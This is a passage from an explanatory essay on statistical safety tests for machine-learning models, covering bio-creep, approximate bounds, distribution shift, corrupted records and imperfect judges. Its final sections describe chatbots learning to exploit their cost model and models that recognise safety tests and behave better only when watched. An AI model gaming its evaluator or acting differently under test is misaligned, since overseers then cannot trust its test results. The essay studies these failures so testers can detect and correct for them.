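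Updates can also make a model worse even when every test gives the correct result. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies this problem under the name "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. If a regulator accepts each new drug that is at most slightly worse than the last one approved, quality can decline a long way over many approvals.

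They simulated diagnostic software that started with a sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and a specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) of about 0.79. An update was acceptable if it improved one of these and lowered the other by no more than 0.05. In one simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing updates that lost 0.025 on one measure and gained half as much on the other, alternating which measure fell. In another, the proposals started from a weaker model, improved for a while, and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows averages over 50 runs.

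| Each update must be acceptable compared with | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final specificity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, ups and downs |
|---|---|---|---|
| the last approved version | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| the original version | 0.779 | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| every approved version | 0.778 | 0.781 | 0.799 |
| (no updates allowed) | 0.788 | 0.787 | 0.697 |

In the simulation of steady decline, comparing each update only with the last version let through about nine updates over 200 time steps, and performance fell by seven percentage points on both measures. Comparing only with the original prevented this, but in the other simulation it let the software lose much of its earlier improvement. Only the comparison with every approved version did well in both. When every proposed update was a large improvement, this method was slower to adopt them, which seems a minor drawback.

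The chatbot company's 5% limit is absolute, so permitted losses can't accumulate past it, and only the chances of error add up across tests. If a limit instead allows each new model to be somewhat worse than the current one, losses can accumulate from version to version, which is called bio-creep. This can happen unless new models are compared with a version older than the last one.

Feng and colleagues cap the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, which was 15 time steps in their simulations. Once a test leaves the window, its share of the error budget becomes available again. With an infinite window, the budget would run out and good updates would almost never pass. For indefinite control, they suggest that human experts carry out a full review every couple of years. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds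 that such methods control the error rate only if the data come from the same population throughout, which is unlikely to hold in a hospital over several years.

### Searching before the test

Training compares a huge number of possible models, but these comparisons don't count towards N, because only one model is tested on the safety data. A longer search makes the developer's forecast of the test result less reliable, so more candidates fail, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

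The remedy is to aim well inside the limit during training. The chatbot method of Chittepu and colleagues, called HC-RLHF, trains the model to be as helpful as possible while satisfying

average harm score + K × (standard deviation of harm scores) ≤ tolerance

where K = 4t/√B + 2t/√m. Here t is the multiplier from Student's t-test (about 1.3 for their delta of 0.1), B is the number of examples in each training batch, and m is the number of safety data points. The final safety test uses a margin of only t/√m standard deviations. With batches of 64, say, and 4,000 safety data points, K is about 0.69 and the test's own margin is about 0.02, so training aims for a margin roughly 34 times as wide.

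Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment, as a good balance between safety and helpfulness. Their proof of the guarantee doesn't use these factors. Factors that are too small cause more candidates to fail the test, and factors that are too large make the model less helpful by adding unnecessary margin.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

Splitting the data leaves less of it for both the search and the safety test. When differences between models are small compared with the noise, the model that looks best on one part often fails on the other. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that selects and tests on all the data at once. Like the reusable holdout, it borrows from differential privacy, adding enough noise to the selection that no single data point can affect it much.

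The method works through a fixed list of policies and calculates a confidence bound for each. It adds random noise to the bounds and to the threshold they have to meet, and keeps the first few policies whose noisy bounds pass. It then tests those few without noise, but at a stricter error level, and returns the best one that passes, or the existing policy if none does. The selection is "ε-stable", meaning that changing one data point changes the probability of any selection by a factor of at most e^ε. The stricter level is

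delta′ = (delta − s) × exp( −mε²/2 − ε√( m ln(2/s) / 2 ) )

where s is a small part of delta, chosen to make delta′ as large as possible. In their experiments delta was 0.1 and ε was 0.1/√m, which gives a delta′ of about 0.081. So selecting and testing on the same data costs less than a fifth of delta. The union bound then has to cover only the policies that survived the selection, at most ten of them, instead of the whole list.

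Cho and colleagues tried this on data from a large technology company that wanted to decide which users should get text messages. They considered 2,949 policies, and a policy had to improve user retention without raising messaging costs by more than 50%. With 12,000 observations and bounds that hold for any sample size, SNPL found a policy it could certify in 99.3% of 300 simulated runs and never returned an unsafe one. Splitting the data, or dividing delta among all 2,949 policies, produced a certified policy in at most 34% of runs.

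SNPL's added noise is worthwhile only when there are many policies and the differences between them are hard to detect. In an artificial example with clearer differences, SNPL certified one of 2,500 policies in 20% of runs. Dividing delta among all the policies succeeded in 54% of runs, and splitting the data, with a quarter used for selection, succeeded in 51%. With 500 policies, SNPL succeeded in 19% of runs and dividing delta in 63%.

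The list of policies must also exist before SNPL is applied to the data. Cho and colleagues used most of a data set of 1.2 million observations to build their list and held back about 13,000 for choosing and testing. A chatbot developer could use SNPL to choose among a thousand finished models, but would still have to keep the test prompts out of the models' training data.

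## When the real error rate is higher than delta

A company can fix delta in advance, test one candidate once, keep its safety data out of training, and still approve unsafe models at a rate far above delta. Delta limits only the chance of error from unlucky sampling. The proof assumes that the formula for the bound is correct, that the test cases are independent and resemble real use, that the records are genuine, and that the scores measure harm. If any of these assumptions is false, the real error rate can be as high as 100%, and the test result may not show it.

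Lowering delta does little to reduce the risk from a wrong premise. Suppose the company thinks there is a 3% chance that one of the premises is badly wrong. Cutting delta from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers its worst-case chance of an unsafe approval from about 4% to about 3.1%, and no further cut can bring it below 3%.

### Approximate bounds and dependent data

For m scores, the bound from Student's t-test, which the statistician William Gosset published in 1908 under the name "Student", is

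upper confidence bound = sample mean + t × s/√m

Here s is the sample standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary, and t is a multiplier that depends on delta and m. With 1,000 scores, t is about 1.65 for a delta of 0.05 and 3.10 for a delta of 0.001. The t margin is usually smaller than Hoeffding's because it depends on how much the sampled scores vary.

The t bound is exact only if the sample mean follows a normal distribution. The central limit theorem implies that the mean of independent scores gets closer to normal as the number of scores grows, but it doesn't give the number needed for a particular problem.

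For the company's labels, a sample of 1,000 is nearly large enough for the t bound to be accurate. The bound allows 39 harmful responses, one more than the exact binomial bound, so a model right at the 5% limit passes 6.0% of the time. The approximation gets worse as delta shrinks. At a delta of 0.001, the t bound allows 32 harmful responses instead of 29, and a model at the limit passes about 0.37% of the time, nearly four times the intended 0.1%.

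Rare, severe harm is much more dangerous. Suppose each of a model's responses has a 1% chance of causing harm with a score of 100, and otherwise scores zero. The mean harm score is 1, above the company's limit of 0.5, so the model is unsafe. But most small samples contain no harm. In such a sample, the mean and standard deviation are both zero, so the upper bound is zero whatever the value of t, and the model passes.

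| Safety data points | Chance that the unsafe model passes |
|---|---|
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

These percentages are the same whether delta is 0.05 or 0.001. A company that tested on 100 data points and reported 99.9% confidence would approve this model more than a third of the time. It would need 688 data points to bring the test's real error rate for this model down to 0.001.

An algorithm that uses the t bound is what Thomas and colleagues call quasi-Seldonian, meaning that it relies on "reasonable but false assumptions". They defend such algorithms as a compromise between bounds that need too much data and methods that give the user no information about the chance of undesirable behaviour. In their simulations with job applicants, the t-test version kept its error rate below delta. That result is a good defence of the t bound for scores that vary moderately, such as errors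 in predicting aptitude, but a poor one for scores that are nearly always zero.

They also warn designers against calling a quasi-Seldonian algorithm Seldonian just because they have listed normality as an assumption, because real problems will satisfy it only approximately. By this rule, the chatbot method of Chittepu and colleagues is quasi-Seldonian when it uses the t-test.

The distribution-free alternative is expensive if the company uses Hoeffding's inequality. With costs between 0 and 100, even a sample with no harm passes only if it has about 60,000 data points. An e-value, the tool introduced earlier for choosing delta late, does far better. Start at 1, and for each response multiply by

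1 + λ × (0.5 − cost)

where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1/99.5. If the mean cost is above 0.5, the average multiplier is below 1, however the costs are distributed between 0 and 100. With the largest λ, each harmless response multiplies the e-value by about 1.005, so it reaches 20, the threshold for a delta of 0.05, after 598 harmless responses. One response costing 100 would reduce it to zero for good. With half that λ, the model needs 1,194 harmless responses, but a cost of 100 only halves the e-value. For rare and severe harm, there is therefore little excuse for the t-test.

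Even an exact formula fails if the data points depend on one another. In the earlier example of 100 prompts reworded ten times each, suppose the model responds the same way to all ten versions of a prompt. A model just over the 5% limit then passes the binomial test whenever at most three of the original 100 prompts produce harmful responses. This happens 26% of the time, even though the company set delta to 0.05 and has 1,000 labels.

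### Conditions that change after the test

Suppose the chatbot responds harmfully to 2% of prompts from adults and 12% of prompts from teenagers. When the company collects its safety data, teenagers send 10% of all prompts, so the overall rate is 3%, and the model passes the binomial test 94% of the time. A year later, teenagers send 40% of prompts, and the overall rate is 6%. Passing was the correct result for the population the company sampled, and a larger sample from that population would only have made passing more likely.

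Giguere, Metevier and colleagues study changes of this kind in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (2022). In a demographic shift, the proportions of different groups change, but the people within each group stay the same in every relevant way. A guarantee for the old population then doesn't imply one for the new.

The Shifty algorithm restores the guarantee by reweighting the safety data. If the company knows the new proportions, it needs no data from the new population. It multiplies each teenager's score by 0.4/0.1 = 4 and each adult's by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. The weighted scores average 6%, which is the rate in the new population, and the company computes its upper bound from them. If the company knows only a range for each proportion, Shifty searches for the mix within those ranges that gives the highest upper bound, and the model must pass the test with that bound.

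This protection requires more prompts. In the example, a few scores now count four times, so the weighted scores vary more, and the company needs nearly seven times as many prompts to get the same t margin.

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on records from the 1994 US census. The models had to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year while treating black and white people similarly. The proportions of men and women changed after training. With delta at 0.05, standard Seldonian algorithms were fair on the original population but frequently unfair after the shift. Shifty's failure rate after the shift was always below 5%. Shifty was about as accurate as the standard algorithms and needed slightly more data.

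Three other methods returned unfair models in every run under one of the two fairness definitions, both before and after the shift, so the shift didn't cause these failures. One of them, RFLearn, also failed in every run under the other definition, but it exceeded the limit by only 0.0175 on average.

These results are based on 25 runs for each amount of data, so a failure rate below 5% means at most one failure. Even 25 runs without a failure would show only that the true failure rate is below about 11%. In a second set of experiments, the algorithms knew only ranges for the new proportions, and the researchers chose the worst permitted population for each model. Standard Seldonian algorithms were often unfair there too, but these experiments don't show how often they would be unfair after a typical shift.

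An earlier dissertation, *Safe and Practical Machine Learning* (Giguere, 2021), reports the same pattern for the Brazilian students' records under five definitions of fairness. The models had to treat men and women similarly while the racial mix of the students changed. That change matters if a model discriminates between the sexes more within one racial group than within another. The user's ranges were wide enough that a group that made up 10% of students at first could make up anywhere from 7% to 37% later. The added protection reduced accuracy and required more data.

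The derivation is better supported than the experiments. *A Reproducibility Case Study of "Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift"* (Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues, 2023) has the title prefix that the journal *ReScience C* uses for failed replications.

Reweighting also can't help if behaviour changes within a group. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) describes cases where disease rates rise faster in one population than in another, or where an economic change affects one group's loan defaults more than another's. A hospital that corrected only for the proportions of the two groups would still have the wrong disease rate within each group.

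Chatbots face a more hostile kind of change, because users who want harmful responses look for prompts that produce them. Chittepu and colleagues say that their guarantee assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and in use. They expect it to weaken if harmful prompts that used to be rare become common, or if people rephrase their requests to avoid detection. Shifty's method offers little help here, because nobody can specify in advance the proportions of prompts that people haven't invented yet.

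*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that wants its lending model not to reduce a disadvantaged group's savings two years after a decision. The bank has records of what happened to people after an older model's predictions. It reweights those records to estimate the new model's effects and computes a bound from the result. The main difficulty is that the guarantee holds only if the world hasn't changed since the bank collected the data, and data on a two-year effect are at least two years old.

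Weber and colleagues' method also assumes that the effect of a prediction doesn't depend on which model made it. This assumption could fail even if only the model changes. If the new model approves many more mortgages in one town, house prices there may rise, and each borrower may end up with less savings than similar borrowers did under the old model.

### Corrupted data

Ordinary sampling error shrinks as the company collects more data, but a single false record can sometimes outweigh all the true ones. *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) shows how this happens in tests that use records from an old policy to check whether a new policy performs at least as well.

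These tests weight each record by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. The ratios for the individual steps multiply, so if the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to take each of ten recorded actions, the record's weight is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

In a common version of the test, the estimate is a weighted average, so the software divides by the total weight of the records. Suppose 1,000 genuine records have a total weight of 1,000, and somebody adds one false record with a weight of 59,000 and a perfect outcome. That record has 98% of the total weight. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new policy's estimated performance is then at least 0.98, even if it failed completely in every genuine record. Subtracting a Hoeffding margin of 0.04 still leaves 0.94, so a useless policy would replace almost any existing one.

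(This version isn't strictly valid even with clean data, because dividing by the total weight makes the scores depend on one another. Ozisik and Thomas include it because it works better in practice and needs less data.)

They conclude that one corrupted record can badly violate the guarantees of several existing methods. Their analysis assumes the worst case, in which the attacker knows both policies, the data, delta and the formula for the bound, and adds the most damaging record possible. Accidental errors will usually do less harm, but they are common. Researchers have trained treatment policies for sepsis on data from doctors' handwritten notes, and a doctor in a busy intensive care unit can write down the wrong drug or patient. False records are also hard to spot, because a genuine rare event can look just as strange.

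Ozisik and Thomas propose capping the weights. The user states how many corrupt records the test should withstand, and the cap limits how far that many records can raise the estimate. The guarantee then holds with high probability, as long as there are no more corrupt records than the user assumed. But the cap also reduces the weight of genuine records in which the new policy did well, so some good policies will fail the test.

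Wrong labels affect the company's chatbot test much less because each label can change the count by only one. But if five harmful responses are labeled "harmless", a model at the 5% limit passes with up to 43 harmful responses, which raises its chance of passing from 4.4% to about 17%. The company can protect itself against any five such errors by lowering the pass mark from 38 to 33. With correct labels, a model with a true rate of 3% would then pass about 75% of the time instead of 94%.

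### When the score isn't the harm

Some labeling errors are accidental, but a judge can also miss the same kind of harmful response repeatedly. If the company's judge misses half of all harmful responses, a model with a true harmful-response rate of 6% appears to have a rate of 3%, and it passes 94% of the time. The bound is still valid, but it applies to the rate at which the judge flags responses.

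The same gap can arise before testing, when the user chooses what to measure. *Beyond Prediction*, by Weber, Metevier and colleagues, describes a social media platform that wants to limit political polarisation and uses sentiment scores as a stand-in. A model could meet the limit on sentiment and still make users more polarised, for example by showing them cheerful posts that all take one side.

Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which people had marked the more harmful response. The training depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score would fit the data equally well. Comparisons alone therefore can't determine which score separates harmless responses from harmful ones. Safe RLHF, which their method builds on, has extra training terms that push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those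 of harmless responses below it. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out but still used a tolerance of zero in their main experiment. Their guarantee about the average score can therefore be sound without showing that the average response is harmless.

They also use the same cost model for training and the safety test. Training rewards the chatbot for low cost scores, so it can learn to give harmful responses that the cost model wrongly scores as low-cost. Holding out prompts doesn't prevent this, because the cost model makes the same kinds of errors on new prompts.

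A different judge provides a partial check. Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their chatbot's responses with Safe RLHF's on 100 unseen prompts. It rated their chatbot's response more harmless on 46 prompts, less harmless on 29, and equally harmless on 25. This is encouraging, but a difference at least this large in either direction would arise about 6% of the time if the two chatbots were equally harmless. A comparison also can't show whether either chatbot meets an absolute limit.

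Work on language-model judges from 2025 and 2026 adapts a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect diagnostic tests. Let s be the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Then

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

If the judge flags 3% of responses, s is 50% and f is zero, the true rate is 6%.

A safety test must also allow for error in the estimate of s. Suppose people identify 200 harmful responses from the candidate, and the judge flags 180 of them. If the company uses half of its 0.05 delta for this estimate, it can conclude that s is at least about 85%. It can cautiously assume that f is zero, because false alarms only make a model look worse. The flagged rate must then be at most 85% of 5%, or 4.25%. Testing against that limit with the other half of delta lowers the pass mark from 38 to 29. The company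 has to split delta because an error in either estimate could cause an unsafe model to pass. If s is really 90% and there are no false alarms, a model with a true rate of 3% passes about 70% of the time.

Another approach, called prediction-powered inference, uses the judge for a large sample and people for a small one. The company calculates the average judge score in the large sample, then adds the average difference between the human and judge labels in the small one. If the judge is biased, the second term corrects for it. Suppose the judge labels 20,000 responses, people and the judge both label another 1,000, and they disagree on 1% of these. With a normal approximation and a delta of 0.05, the margin is about 0.56 percentage points, compared with 0.89 from the 1,000 human labels alone. (The normal approximation makes this test quasi-Seldonian. If the small sample happened to contain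 no disagreements, it would understate the judge's errors in the same way as the t-test understates rare harm.)

Both corrections require fresh human labels for the candidate's responses, because a judge that catches 90% of an old model's harmful responses may catch far fewer from a new model that has learned to produce responses the judge accepts. Both also treat the human labels as correct, so neither will reveal a kind of harm that people can't recognise, such as a subtle flaw in computer code.

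### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently because it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and tended to behave better when they did. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test in one model, it misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. This suggests that recognising the test partly caused the good behaviour. In 2026, outside evaluators reported that some newer models mentioned being tested so often that good results were hard to interpret.

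A model that can recognise tests breaks the premise that test cases resemble use. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful responses to 10% of prompts in ordinary use, but recognises 70% of test prompts as tests and never responds harfully to those. It then responds harmfully to 10% of the remaining 30%, or 3% of all test prompts. With 1,000 test prompts, it passes the binomial test 94% of the time. With 10,000, it would pass almost every time.

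Developers often train models on prompts that look like safety tests, and a model may learn to be careful only with prompts in that style. This affects the guarantee in the same way as deliberate deception would.

Shifty's reweighting could correct the error rate only if the company knew which test cases the model recognised. It may not know, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. If it did know, it could treat the recognised and unrecognised cases as the two groups. In the example, it would multiply the scores of the unrecognised cases by 1/0.3 and those of the recognised cases by zero, which would give the correct rate of 10%. If the model recognises every test case, there are no unrecognised cases to reweight, and the correction would require dividing by zero.

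It would be better to make the test cases indistinguishable from real ones, so that the model can't behave differently during a test. For an ordinary chatbot, the company can draw test prompts at random from real conversations, with the same instructions and formatting that the model receives in use. This is harder for an agent that sends emails or moves money, because a safe test needs imitation accounts and recipients, and small flaws can reveal that they are fake.

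Test cases don't have to resemble real ones perfectly. Suppose that, given an equal mix of the two, no method could tell which was which more than 51% of the time. Then the model's rate of harm in use can exceed its rate in the test by at most 2 percentage points, because a larger gap could itself be used to tell them apart more than 51% of the time. The company could keep its 5% limit by testing against a limit of 3%. The 51% figure is hard to establish. The company can train a classifier to separate test cases from real ones, and if the classifier succeeds, the test needs more work. If it fails, the model may still detect a difference that the classifier missed.
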